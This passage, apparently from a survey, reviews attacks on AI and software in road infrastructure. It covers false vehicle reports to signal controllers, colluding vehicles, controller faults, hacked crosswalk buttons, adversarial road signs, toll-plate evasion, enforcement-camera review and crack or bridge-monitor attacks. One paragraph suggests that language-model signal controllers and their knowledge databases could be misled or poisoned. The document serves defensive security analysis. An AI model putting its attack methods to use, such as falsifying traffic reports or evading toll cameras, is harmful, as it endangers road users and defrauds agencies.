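In a separate test of ten runs, the attacker had the controller's actual weights. With a limit of 10 per lane, this white-box attack produced an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for the surrogate attack. The wait rose to 56.4 seconds when the white-box attacker could also raise or lower any of the 16 reported numbers, which nobody could do from one approach. An agency with this controller would gain very little by keeping the network secret and much more by protecting the reports.

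### Who waits longer

Every attack through the north approach left the average wait below the 38.9 seconds of the fixed-time plan, but that plan is a weak baseline because it was probably a poor fit for the junction. The learned controller cut the wait by 86%, whereas the simulations described earlier found 46% less delay than with fixed timing. Those simulations also found 11 to 32% less delay than with a well-tuned actuated controller. If that margin also held for waiting times in Cologne, an actuated controller would average about 6 to 8 seconds. The attacked controller's average wait of 15.4 seconds would then be at least about twice that of the ordinary equipment it replaced.

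The average also hides differences between approaches. With the surrogate attack and a limit of 10, the wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the north approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The north approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%, and to 72% with a limit of 20. The controller also changed phase less often, so it lost less time to yellow. The added delay came from giving the north approach green time that the others needed.

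A selfish driver would therefore save half a second, which is a weak motive. Someone who wanted to delay traffic on the cross street would gain much more from false reports.

The attack increased waits proportionally more when traffic was lighter. With 20% less traffic and a limit of 20, the wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds, about seven times the normal level. With 20% more traffic, it rose from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds, about three times the normal level.

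These results come from one simulated junction, and Saleh and colleagues tested no defence, not even a plausibility check on how fast a queue can grow. The controller they studied in detail is more susceptible than most. When they trained five others with the same settings but different random starts, a limit of 10 raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds (range 10.0 to 13.3). Susceptibility therefore depends to some extent on the training run, but all five controllers were vulnerable.

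### Colluding vehicles in Monaco

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulates a network of 30 signalized junctions in Monaco, with a learned controller that shares information between neighbouring junctions. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 collude to shorten their own trips. Each colluding vehicle can claim to be up to ten vehicles, perhaps by carrying several certificates.

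The colluders use reinforcement learning too. Each one sees the time, its location, and the traffic at the next junction, including any other colluders there, and chooses how many vehicles to report. They exchange information because two colluders on crossing roads would otherwise compete for the same green. Qu and colleagues compared this with a rule that always reports ten:

| Colluders' reports | Colluders' wait (seconds) | Others' wait (seconds) | Colluders' trip (seconds) | Others' trip (seconds) |
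|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 | 25.3 | 83.3 | 121.8 |
| Always ten | 2.0 | 37.6 | 69.8 | 134.6 |
| Learned | 1.2 | 40.9 | 69.1 | 138.1 |

Qu and colleagues stress that the learned attack cut the colluders' waiting time by 41% compared with the simple rule. That reduction is 0.8 seconds, on top of the more than 13 seconds the simple rule had already saved them.

The other drivers lost far more in total than the colluders gained. With the learned attack, 30 colluders saved about 14 seconds each and 463 other drivers lost about 16 seconds each, so the others lost nearly 18 seconds for every second the colluders saved. The others' losses varied widely across the five runs, so this ratio is rough. The colluders' benefit also shrinks as the group grows, because they increasingly compete with each other.

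One suggested defence is to update the controller often, since colluding drivers might need a year or more of real driving to learn to attack it. This would do little against drivers who always claim to be ten vehicles, because that attack requires no learning.

### Connected signals that do not learn

I-SIG uses the same kind of vehicle messages as the Cologne controller but contains no neural network. It estimates when each vehicle will arrive and searches for the signal timing with the least total delay, using dynamic programming, a conventional optimization method. It has run at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, where it reduced total delay by 26.6%.

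Chen and colleagues attacked it in simulation with one vehicle that had a valid certificate and lied about its position and speed. The total delay rose by up to 68.1%. If the delay without I-SIG is 100, I-SIG lowers it to 73.4, and the attack raises it to

73.4 × 1.681 ≈ 123.4

The junction would have done better without the system.

A shortcut in the program gives a single vehicle this much influence. Roadside computers are too slow to plan far ahead, so the developers limited the number of signal stages in each plan. Within that limit, the program first selects the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then compares their delays. A false report of a vehicle with a very late arrival time can therefore make the program hold a green for that vehicle while real vehicles wait elsewhere.

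I-SIG is also vulnerable when many vehicles don't broadcast, because it has to estimate their positions from the vehicles that do. An attacker in a parked car could exploit this. Chen and colleagues simulated the attack on a map of a real junction, with traffic counts from an hour of their own video. Left-turn queues grew until they blocked the neighbouring lanes, and during the jam 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

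That study assumed the attacker had I-SIG's source code. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) removed this assumption. Its attacker watched 30 hours of simulated traffic and trained decision trees to predict the green times. The trees imitated the signal controller so closely that using them to run the junction, with no false data, raised delay by only 1.5%. One false vehicle with a carefully chosen arrival time raised delay by 19%, and up to ten false vehicles, chosen for their effect on the vehicle count, raised it by 23%.

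Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) used learning only for the attacker. Their program learned how quickly to add fake vehicles to congest one approach of a junction whose signal controller uses waiting times.

### How much of the weakness comes from deep learning?

The Cologne study does half of the comparison needed to answer this. It tests both crude and calculated false queues on a learned controller, and the calculated ones are barely more effective. If the network had a weakness that the attacker could exploit, the gradient attack, which had full access to the weights, should have found a much more effective false report than the maximum queue. In Monaco, too, nearly all of the gain came from crude false reports.

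The evidence lacks a test of the same false queue on a conventional controller at the same junction. Some conventional controllers, such as one that always gives green to the longest queue, would clearly fail.

Conventional signal software can fail at least as badly. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, tested Open Controller, a program used in signal trials in Helsinki. When they sent it a steady stream of detector requests for one movement, it kept extending that movement's green, and a conflicting phase got no green for 600 seconds. After they fixed the fault, that phase got its green within 28 seconds.

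The results of these studies can't show which type of controller is more vulnerable, because the junctions, the traffic and the number of false vehicles all differ. Ten invented vehicles per lane nearly tripled the average wait in Cologne, while one false vehicle raised delay under I-SIG by up to 68%. The evidence suggests that most of the harm a realistic attacker caused in these experiments came from controllers acting on unverified reports, and that replacing the neural network with conventional software would not remove it.

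Deep learning may still make the problem harder to fix. Chen and colleagues could trace I-SIG's weakness to a specific planning limit, and Gao and Liu could correct individual faults in the code. In the Cologne network, no single line of code gives the north approach too much green, and controllers trained in the same way differed in how badly they failed. The unrestricted attack, at 56.4 seconds, may also exploit weaknesses particular to the network. But no experiment tested an unrestricted attack on a conventional controller, which would presumably also perform badly if every reading were false.

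### Attacks on larger networks and language models

In cooperative perception, automated vehicles share the positions of other vehicles that their sensors detect. These newer messages make it easier for one vehicle to invent many. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) simulated one fake automated vehicle that reported invented vehicles around it, which raised average delay under a learned controller by 62.5%. The attacker would need only one false identity, but in Li's poster on the same attack (2025), the attacker has the same view of the traffic as the controller.

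Other studies test attacks on networks of junctions. Some attacks occur only when the controller is nearly undecided between phases, which makes them harder to notice. Saleh and colleagues tried a version of this in Cologne, where the controller was rarely undecided. The attack altered only 4% of decisions and did not change the average wait. They note that the method would need retuning for each junction, so this result doesn't show that the method fails elsewhere.

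In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used seven simulated road networks based on real cities to test random noise, missing sensors, and attacks that query the controller to find changes that would alter its choice or lead to a poor one. Their software reconstructs the likely traffic state from corrupted readings, but assumes that another system has already detected the problem. They report that it shortened travel times by 6.77% under noise and attack. They also ran it for more than nine hours with roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller. This trial showed that the software could keep up in real time, but did not test an attack on a working junction.

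Language models are beginning to control traffic signals as well. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses cooperating language models to choose signals across a network. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) is more cautious, using a language model to adjust an existing controller after an incident, with a database of traffic knowledge as a reference. There appears to be no published attack on either design. A false report of a queue would probably mislead a language model as easily as a smaller network, since both rely only on the reports. The database is another target, because someone who could edit it might change the model's adjustments without tampering with a sensor. In the Chinese deployment of Traffic-R1, experts review each routine timing plan before it takes effect, which gives them a chance to notice a strange one.

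### Break-ins at signals and crossings

An attacker who can log in to signal equipment doesn't need to fool a model. Gao and Liu cite a 2014 study in which Branden Ghena and colleagues took control of a deployed signal system through weaknesses in its network. Gao and Liu themselves tested three conventional controllers with public source code: Open Controller, openTLC, and SCOPE, which has run at a junction in Orlando, Florida.

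They found 17 security-relevant faults. An attacker could trigger four of them over the network without a password, and another four with permission only to send detector data. For example, SCOPE accepted a yellow time of zero, after which its signals went directly from green to red. It also accepted a pedestrian clearance time of zero, which cut the total crossing time from ten seconds to five. In Open Controller, a command to stop and restart during a green had the same effect as a zero yellow time in SCOPE in all ten test runs.

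Seven of the 17 faults can occur without an attacker. In three pairs of crossing movements, openTLC gave both movements a green light at once during ordinary requests, because its conflict table omitted those pairs. Gao and Liu ran the software on test computers and did not attack any working junction. The Helsinki trials also used an unpublished component between the program and the signals, so it isn't clear how many of the faults could have affected real signals.

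The best-documented recent intrusion on real streets involved much simpler equipment, pedestrian crossing buttons. On 12 April 2025, buttons in Menlo Park, Palo Alto and Redwood City, California, began playing fake messages in the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The cause emerged in December, according to SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks With Fake Elon Musk* (2025). Hernandez obtained emails, described in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, showing that Caltrans, the state transportation department, never changed the manufacturer's default passwords. Newer buttons use Bluetooth, so a person nearby with a phone could replace the audio. Replacing it on older models would require opening a control box.

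The emails may not explain every case. Of the affected buttons, Caltrans operated only those in Menlo Park, according to the Mountain View Voice. Hackers also altered buttons in Seattle. GeekWire's *Seattle crosswalk hack more mischievous than malicious but not entirely harmless* suggests that default passwords were a likely route there but does not confirm it. The Almanac reports that the buttons used a four-digit code with a default of 1234, and that Polara, the manufacturer, has since added a lockout after two wrong attempts.

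The hackers changed only the sound, but as the disability-rights site LFLegal (2025) points out, the false messages replaced the ones that tell blind pedestrians when to wait and when to cross. The three jurisdictions then switched the audio off, which stopped the prank but left those pedestrians without the messages for longer.

### What a conflict monitor prevents

Signal cabinets usually contain a conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit. This separate device checks the power going to the lamps against a list of movements that may have green together. If it detects a forbidden combination, it disconnects the controller and puts the junction into flashing operation, typically flashing red, which drivers treat as a four-way stop. Many monitors also react if a yellow is missing or too short.

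Huang and colleagues explain in their I-SIG study that this hardware limits what false vehicle data can do. The data can change the order and length of greens but can't produce conflicting greens, force the junction into flashing red, or change the minimum and maximum green times. An intruder inside the controller might still trigger flashing red by ordering conflicting greens. The monitor would prevent a likely collision, but the flashing red would cause a traffic jam.

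Applied to the incidents above, a correctly configured monitor would probably do the following:

| Problem | Would the monitor stop it? |
|---|---|
| Conflicting greens in openTLC | Yes, if its own list of conflicts is correct |
| Green directly to red in SCOPE or Open Controller | Yes, if it checks the yellow |
| Pedestrian clearance of zero in SCOPE | Probably not |
| No green for 600 seconds in Open Controller | Only if the hardware also limits green time |
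| Extra green for invented vehicles in Cologne | No |
| False voice messages at a crossing | No |

Gao and Liu tested without cabinet monitors, so some of the faults they found would do less harm on the street than in the laboratory. SCOPE has a software counterpart to these monitors, a second controller that checks the first, and its failures show why the check needs to be independent and well tested. When Gao and Liu shut down the second controller, the first kept showing green and reported normal operation.

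None of these checks would catch the false queues in Cologne, because the controller only chooses permitted phases and gives each change its full yellow. A limit on green time would shorten each green for the north approach, but the controller could give that approach another green as soon as the rules allowed.

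## Altered signs, number plates and enforcement images

An attacker who can't reach a camera's image files has to change something in its view to mislead it. Researchers have mostly tried this on road signs, which belong to road agencies but are read by neural networks in passing cars. Altered signs regularly fool research models, but when one group tried published attacks on four commercial cars, nearly all the attacks failed. Drivers can save money by evading tolls and fines, and their task is easier because they only have to stop an agency's camera from reading a plate or detecting a phone.

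### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack edits the image that a network receives, while a physical attack changes the scene before a camera photographs it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Outline of Deception* that physical attacks typically need much larger changes because the camera and the surroundings weaken the effect.

Distance removes a lot of detail. If a sign is 120 pixels wide from 5 metres away, it is only 20 pixels wide from 30 metres, and a mark that was three pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel. The viewing angle distorts the pattern, sun and shade change its colours, movement blurs it, and image compression discards fine detail. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) designed their patterns to work across simulated views that included angles of up to 35 degrees, brightness changes of 20%,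 motion blur, and signs only 18 pixels wide.

Researchers usually report their results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

An attempted attack can be counted as one photograph, one video frame or one complete drive past the sign. The choice matters because a car's camera records the same sign many times as it approaches, so an attack that works in 80% of frames can still fail in many of them.

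### Three recent attacks on signs

Several attacks from 2025 try to alter signs in ways that people won't notice or find suspicious. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 4,529 photographs of clean and damaged signs, then searched for simulated cracks, fading and dirt that would mislead a classifier. Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns in near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. Ji and colleagues changed only a thin band around the edge of the sign, leaving its number or symbol unchanged.

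| Study | Digital success | Physical test | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irshad and colleagues | 91.4% and 93.3% on two datasets | Printed signs, photographed by phone | Example photographs, no rate |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 76% to 100% in dim light, for sign classifiers | Sign in a car park, with the camera standing still | 80% to 100% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | As above | Camera in a car at 10 and 30 km/h | 80% to 99% of frames |
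| Ji and colleagues | 80% to 92% on four models | A4 prints, photographed by phone | 78.3% on the model they attacked, 43% to 52% on three others |

The physical tests were easier for the attacker than real road conditions would be. Ji and colleagues took their photographs from at most 1.5 metres away. At that distance, a print 20 cm wide looks as large as a 60 cm road sign at 4.5 metres, when a car has almost passed it. Even within this range, the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. Ji and colleagues also printed the patterns that had transferred best to other models in the digital tests, so an ordinary pattern would probably do worse.

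Zimmer and colleagues came closer to real conditions by filming from a moving car. But they tested their own networks, using cameras without an infrared filter, which they argue many car cameras also lack. Daylight is a bigger obstacle to the attacks. The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, much dimmer than a sunny afternoon. In their simulations, one attack that succeeded 92% of the time at 2,000 lux succeeded only 41% at 4,000.

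All three attacks are also less effective against a network that the attacker hasn't seen. Simulated damage designed for one classifier fooled the others 45% to 64% of the time on one of Irshad and colleagues' datasets, and 28% to 41% on the other. These figures include ordinary errors, because the classifiers misread about 10% and 4% of the unaltered signs, respectively.

Irshad and colleagues misleadingly describe their simulated damage as emerging "passively over time". Real signs do wear out, but the simulated cracks follow a pattern optimised to fool a network, so somebody would have to put them on the sign. In a survey, 32 people rated the damage 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for photographs of real signs. A maintenance crew could easily mistake it for ordinary wear, but replacing the sign would end the attack.

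Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two other attacks that a daytime inspection would miss. One uses patches that mislead a sign-reading system only when headlights shine on them at night. The other uses flickering light that people can't see but that leaves stripes in a camera's image.

### Do the attacks work on commercial cars?

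*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Later research mostly went back to academic models, so it was unclear how many cars such attacks could affect.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three older attacks on four recent cars from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025. The attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, hide a sign from a network, and their original researchers had shown that each could fool models it wasn't designed for. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared every attack on two surrogate models. They then drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised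 speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

They ran each combination three times. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both used a stop sign and the same car, the attack hid the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for models that the attacker hadn't seen.

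The original rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate of the three, at 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, at 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, which might explain some failures. However, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals on the models they were designed for, and their version of SIB did better.

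### Why single images overstate the effect

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. If a car stores a sign until it has passed the sign's location, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent detection at every moment when the car could recognise it.

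Let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates at m such moments. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach as

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

For an attack that makes the car detect a false sign, one success is enough, so the chance is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time at each of five moments, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1% of the time but creates a false one 96.9% of the time. The average success rate over single images is 50% in both cases.

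They then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors on the research models they were designed for, at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied the first formula at ordinary driving speeds:

| Attack | Average success on single frames | Estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 results show that the difference comes from distance. The attack succeeded in nearly every frame taken from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of those taken from between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would almost certainly recognise the sign before passing it.

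The same correction applies to the near-infrared attack, which hid the sign in 85.7% of frames at 30 km/h. A car at that speed covers the last 30 metres in 3.6 seconds. If the car needs one second to recognise and store a sign, the attack's chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is about 0.857^3.6, or 57%.

Memory of stop signs can't explain all the failed attacks on the commercial cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks Wang and colleagues tried, and the only car they fooled did have it. The attacks probably failed largely because they didn't carry over from the surrogate models to the cars' own networks.

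The formula also treats each moment as independent of the others, which may make hiding a sign look harder than it is. A sticker that fools a network at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too. The car tests fit this, since every combination worked either all three times or not at all.

An attack is also harder to sustain at low speed, because the car takes longer to reach the sign. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph, but in under four at 30 mph. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 80% of the one-second periods, independently of each other. It would hide the sign for the full 50 metres on less than 1% of approaches at 5 mph, but on about 44% at 30 mph. The slow drive on the car park roof, which Wang and colleagues chose for safety, was therefore a hard test for the attacker. It is good evidence that these attacks don't work on most cars as they are, but weaker evidence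 that an attack would fail in normal traffic.

False signs may be a larger risk than hidden ones, because the system's memory of signs it has detected helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that a false stop sign based on SIB would succeed 64.2% of the time on research models it wasn't designed for, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one. They didn't test false signs on the commercial cars.

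### Number plates and tolls

The cameras that agencies run differ in how many views they get of a vehicle. A traffic-counting camera, like a sign reader in a car, gets several views, so its tracking software can still count a vehicle that the network misses in some frames. Hiding one car from the camera on a road with 1,000 vehicles an hour would change the count by only 0.1%, and the driver would gain nothing.

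Drivers can save money by evading toll cameras, whereas altering a road sign usually gains a person nothing. A driver who pays $6 twice a day on 240 days a year would save $2,880 by avoiding the tolls.

Drivers can interfere with a plate reader in several ways, with different consequences:

| What the driver does | What the reader outputs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the plate or leaves it dirty | Nothing, or a number with a low score | A person checks the image, or nobody pays the toll |
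| Alters a character | A wrong number, possibly with a high score | No matching vehicle, or a bill for a stranger |
| Displays a copy of another car's plate | The number on the plate, read correctly | A bill for the other car's owner |

The operator would have to detect a copied plate from something other than its characters, such as a car of the wrong make or colour for that plate. A more robust network would not help, because the existing one already reads the plate correctly.

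A driver could also try a pattern designed to mislead the network. The only feedback would be whether a bill arrived, so 1,000 trials at two trips per working day would take about two years. The driver could develop the pattern on a surrogate model instead, but the tests on commercial cars suggest the pattern might well fail on the real reader. Covering the plate requires no knowledge of the network.

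Covering a plate also makes taking several pictures much less useful. If each of five pictures had an independent 80% chance of being unreadable, all five would be unreadable only 33% of the time. But a cover that makes the plate unreadable in one picture will probably do the same in the rest, unless the angle or light changes a lot between them.

The law affects this calculation through the penalty. If T is the toll, F is the fine for hiding a plate and p is the chance of getting caught on one trip, a driver who cares only about money comes out ahead when

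p × F < T

With a toll of $6 and a fine of $500, a driver who evades the toll saves money on average if the chance of getting caught is below 1.2%. At 1.2%, the driver would get about six fines in 480 trips and break even. Doubling the fine would have the same effect as doubling the chance of getting caught.

Many jurisdictions ban covered or altered plates, but what a ban covers depends on its wording. A rule that a plate must be legible to people might not apply to a pattern that prevents only software from reading it. A rule against interfering with a camera's reading would apply whether or not people could still read the plate.

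### From a flagged image to a fine

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for cameras used to detect phone and seat-belt offences. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the company Acusensus developed the cameras, and the state's transport department first deployed them in July 2021.

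A network checks each photograph for possible offences, and a person at the vendor reviews any image it flags. If that reviewer agrees, staff at the Queensland Revenue Office check the image again before they issue a fine. In 2024, the network made 208.4 million assessments, using 9 portable devices and cameras over 12 fixed lanes, and passed 2.7 million to the vendor's reviewers. WhichCar reports about 137,000 manual reviews and 114,000 fines for the year. The 137,000 is probably the number that reached the revenue office, because it is far below 2.7 million.

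| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the network | 208.4 million | – |
| Flagged and reviewed at the vendor | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed at the revenue office (probably) | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83% |

The percentages are approximate. The network can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seat belt, so the figures are not numbers of drivers, and the fines include some that the state later withdrew.

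If a person needed five seconds for each assessment, checking all of them would take about 289,000 hours a year. Checking only those the network flags would take about 3,750 hours, roughly what two people work in a year.

The reviewers also seem to do more than approve what the network flags, since the vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the images they saw. The network's threshold is deliberately low. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the network's output while its accuracy improves.

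A second review also catches many of the first reviewers' mistakes. If the revenue office rejected 23,000 images because they showed no offence, the vendor's reviewers had wrongly passed about 0.9% of the roughly 2.6 million flagged images that showed none. At the same error rate, the revenue office would wrongly pass only about 200 of the 23,000. The true number could be higher because the office sees images that the vendor's reviewers had already misjudged. The office may also have rejected some of the 23,000 for other reasons.

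The Queensland Audit Office found that the department had useful controls, including the two reviews, weekly audits and quarterly performance meetings, but hadn't carried out a full ethical risk assessment. The department therefore doesn't know whether those controls are complete or how well they work. WhichCar reports the audit as saying that the human review may not be robust enough to ensure fairness, which is a broader criticism than the audit's own.

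### Offences that nobody reviews

Human reviewers can catch the network's false alarms but not the offences it misses, because they see only the images it flags. In Queensland, the vendor's staff did not have to review about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. If one in 1,000 of those showed an offence, the network missed about 206,000, far more than the number of fines. The real rate could be much higher or lower, and it cannot be worked out from the counts of reviews and fines.

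Evasion is easier than false accusation, because an attacker who caused the network to flag an innocent driver would still have to convince two reviewers, while a driver trying to avoid detection only has to keep the network's score under the threshold. Drivers can do this by holding a phone below the camera's view, without a calculated pattern. The camera may capture only one or a few images of each vehicle, so a success rate on single images is a better guide here than for a car approaching a sign.

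Lowering the threshold would catch more offences but send more images to reviewers. If the Queensland network flagged 2.6% of assessments instead of 1.3%, the vendor would have to review about 5.4 million a year. Even then, nobody would know how many offences the network had missed.

Feedback from reviewers also lacks examples of offences that the network missed. In Queensland, the revenue office reports on the network's performance to the department, which passes the comments to the vendor. Comments on flagged images can help the vendor reduce false alarms.

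To estimate how many offences it misses, an agency would need people to review a large random sample of unflagged images. Even if reviewers checked 10,000 images and found no offences, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Over a year of Queensland's assessments, that would be about 62,000 missed offences, more than half the number of fines.

Somebody independent of the vendor should choose the sample, since a missed offence counts against the vendor's product. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that in Victoria the contractor Jenoptik runs the cameras and the AI, and the police decide whether to issue a fine. The audit found that the process for verifying images and issuing fines works as intended, but that the justice department could do more to check Jenoptik's performance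 data independently and to meet privacy requirements. Sampling could make those requirements harder to meet, because the agency would have to keep some photographs of drivers whom the network had not flagged, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

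## Deliberate errors in pavement and bridge inspection

Changing a road repair takes more than fooling one camera for a moment, as a driver does by hiding a number plate. The survey adds up the damage in many images, and the agency will repeat it, often within a year. Seven literature searches found no published attack on a crack or pothole detector, but few researchers seem to have tried one, so this is not evidence that the detectors are safe. The searches did not look separately for attacks on deterioration forecasts. In the closest experiments, researchers attacked models that monitor bridges and other structures, mostly in laboratories.

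### What an attack has to achieve

An attacker can hide damage so that a bad road is not repaired, or fake damage so that the agency spends money on a sound one. As with accidental errors, either change matters only if it moves the road across a treatment threshold.

The poor Iowa road described earlier has a PCI of 48.4, and its rating changes if a model misses a little over one sixth of its alligator cracking. Suppose that half a mile of this road appears in 132 images of 20 feet each, with the cracking spread evenly among them. An attacker would have to hide the cracking in 23 images, or 460 feet of road, to change the rating. If the attack works on 40% of images, altering 58 should be enough on average. An attack that fails on most of the images it alters can still change the rating, because the condition score is averaged over the whole section. Hiding a stop sign is harder in this respect,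 because a car needs to recognise the sign only once.

Repeated surveys are more of an obstacle to an attacker. Roads don't improve without repairs, so a rise from 48 to 58 would look odd to anyone who compared two years. It is safer to repeat the previous score. If the road scored 52 last year, making it score 52 again adds only 3.6 points, and the road just seems not to have got worse. The next survey without tampering would show a sudden drop, but that may not matter to an attacker who only needs a delay.

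A road agency is more likely to discover a false report of damage than damage that an attack has hidden. A repair crew sent to a sound road would probably notice the error, but a good score does not prompt a repair visit.

### Where an attacker could interfere

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Roads affected | How somebody might discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | A traffic lane, for long enough to treat hundreds of feet | One section | By looking at the road, or at a depth map, which paint barely changes |
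| Image files | The vendor's or agency's storage, or the link between them | Any section whose files the attacker edits | By comparing the files with original copies or new photographs |
| Model | The software, its settings or its training data | Every road that the model scores | By testing it on images that people have labelled |
| Final database | A login with permission to edit | Any section | From a log of changes, or by recalculating scores from the images |

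An insider who can change the scores in the database would edit the images only if someone might recalculate the scores from them. The insider could retouch a photograph to remove the crack, which would fool both people and software, or add a calculated pattern that makes the model miss a crack people can still see.

Retouching is usually the better choice if people review the images. The calculated pattern's one advantage is that the photograph looks genuine and the miss looks like an ordinary software error. That excuse would be believable because the Texas detectors did badly on several types of defect in a new county with no attacker involved.

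The simplest way to tamper with a defect-detection model is to raise its confidence cut-off. This single change makes it report fewer defects on every road. A vendor could defend the change as a way to reduce false alarms, and it might in fact reduce them.

### Attacks on crack images

In *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023) used 458 photographs of cracked concrete to test whether their method could show where a crack was. They tested a defect detector's resistance to attack only on more than 5,800 photographs of apples, half of them damaged by worms.

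Many crack models use segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. (The Texas networks draw boxes instead.) An attacker adjusts the image to increase a loss that averages over all N pixels:

L = (1 / N) × sum over all pixels of −log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) used this loss and several others, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255.

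Crack pixels are rare. A crack three pixels wide running across an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels covers 3,000 pixels, or 0.3% of the image. An attack that used the formula unchanged would mostly target the other 99.7%, and would tend to cover the road with false cracks that any reviewer would notice. To hide the crack, the attacker therefore adds up the loss over the crack pixels alone.

If that attack succeeds completely, the network still classifies 99.7% of pixels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure behind mAP50, is stricter. It divides the area shared by the network's marking and the correct one by their combined area, counted here in pixels, so it is zero for the hidden crack. But IoU can exaggerate an error. If the network marks the same crack one pixel too far to the side, the two markings share a width of two pixels and together cover four, so the IoU is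 0.5, even though the crack's length and width, which determine the condition score, haven't changed. A useful test of an attack would therefore report the change in the condition score.

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on networks for everyday photographs and street scenes, including 22 networks trained to resist attack. The table gives results in percent for one network design on street scenes. The class IoU is an average that weights every class equally, however few pixels the class covers.

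| Training | Pixel accuracy, no attack | Pixel accuracy, attacked | Class IoU, no attack | Class IoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| Half of the images attacked | 91.8 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| All images attacked | 83.3 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

Training only on attacked images cuts the class IoU by more than half even when nobody attacks, though the defence looks reasonable by pixel accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues also found that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones, and suggest that some of the most robust models protect large objects at the expense of small ones. If the same happened with cracks, a hardened detector could miss more damage in normal use, which might cost an agency more than a rare attack.

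The attack method also applies to crack models, because it works on any network whose gradients the attacker can calculate. It's less clear that the numerical results apply too. A crack is small in area but may run across the whole image, so a network can detect it from many places along its length. Developers also often give crack pixels extra weight in training, which could make real cracks harder to hide and false ones easier to create.

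*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing segmentation models as significantly vulnerable and proposes a new attack for use in training.

### Attacks on bridge monitors

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors on a structure to look for damage. A crack makes a bridge less stiff, which changes how it vibrates when a lorry crosses. A neural network can learn to recognise this change from accelerometer readings.

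*On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to attack such a model. It used recordings from a three-storey test frame at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a shaker moves the base and an adjustable bumper imitates damage. With full knowledge of the model, the researchers found a single transformation that made it misclassify every recording in the dataset. A false sensor could apply this transformation continuously, without calculating a new change for each signal. The attack would therefore keep working over repeated measurements, unlike an attack on one recording.

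Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, used a 1:20 scale model of a real bridge. They loaded it until cracks formed, which gave four states ranging from undamaged to two larger cracks. They towed a 0.3 kg car across the model and recorded the vibrations with 18 accelerometers. The network identified the correct state for 99.5% of samples, although that figure includes its training data.

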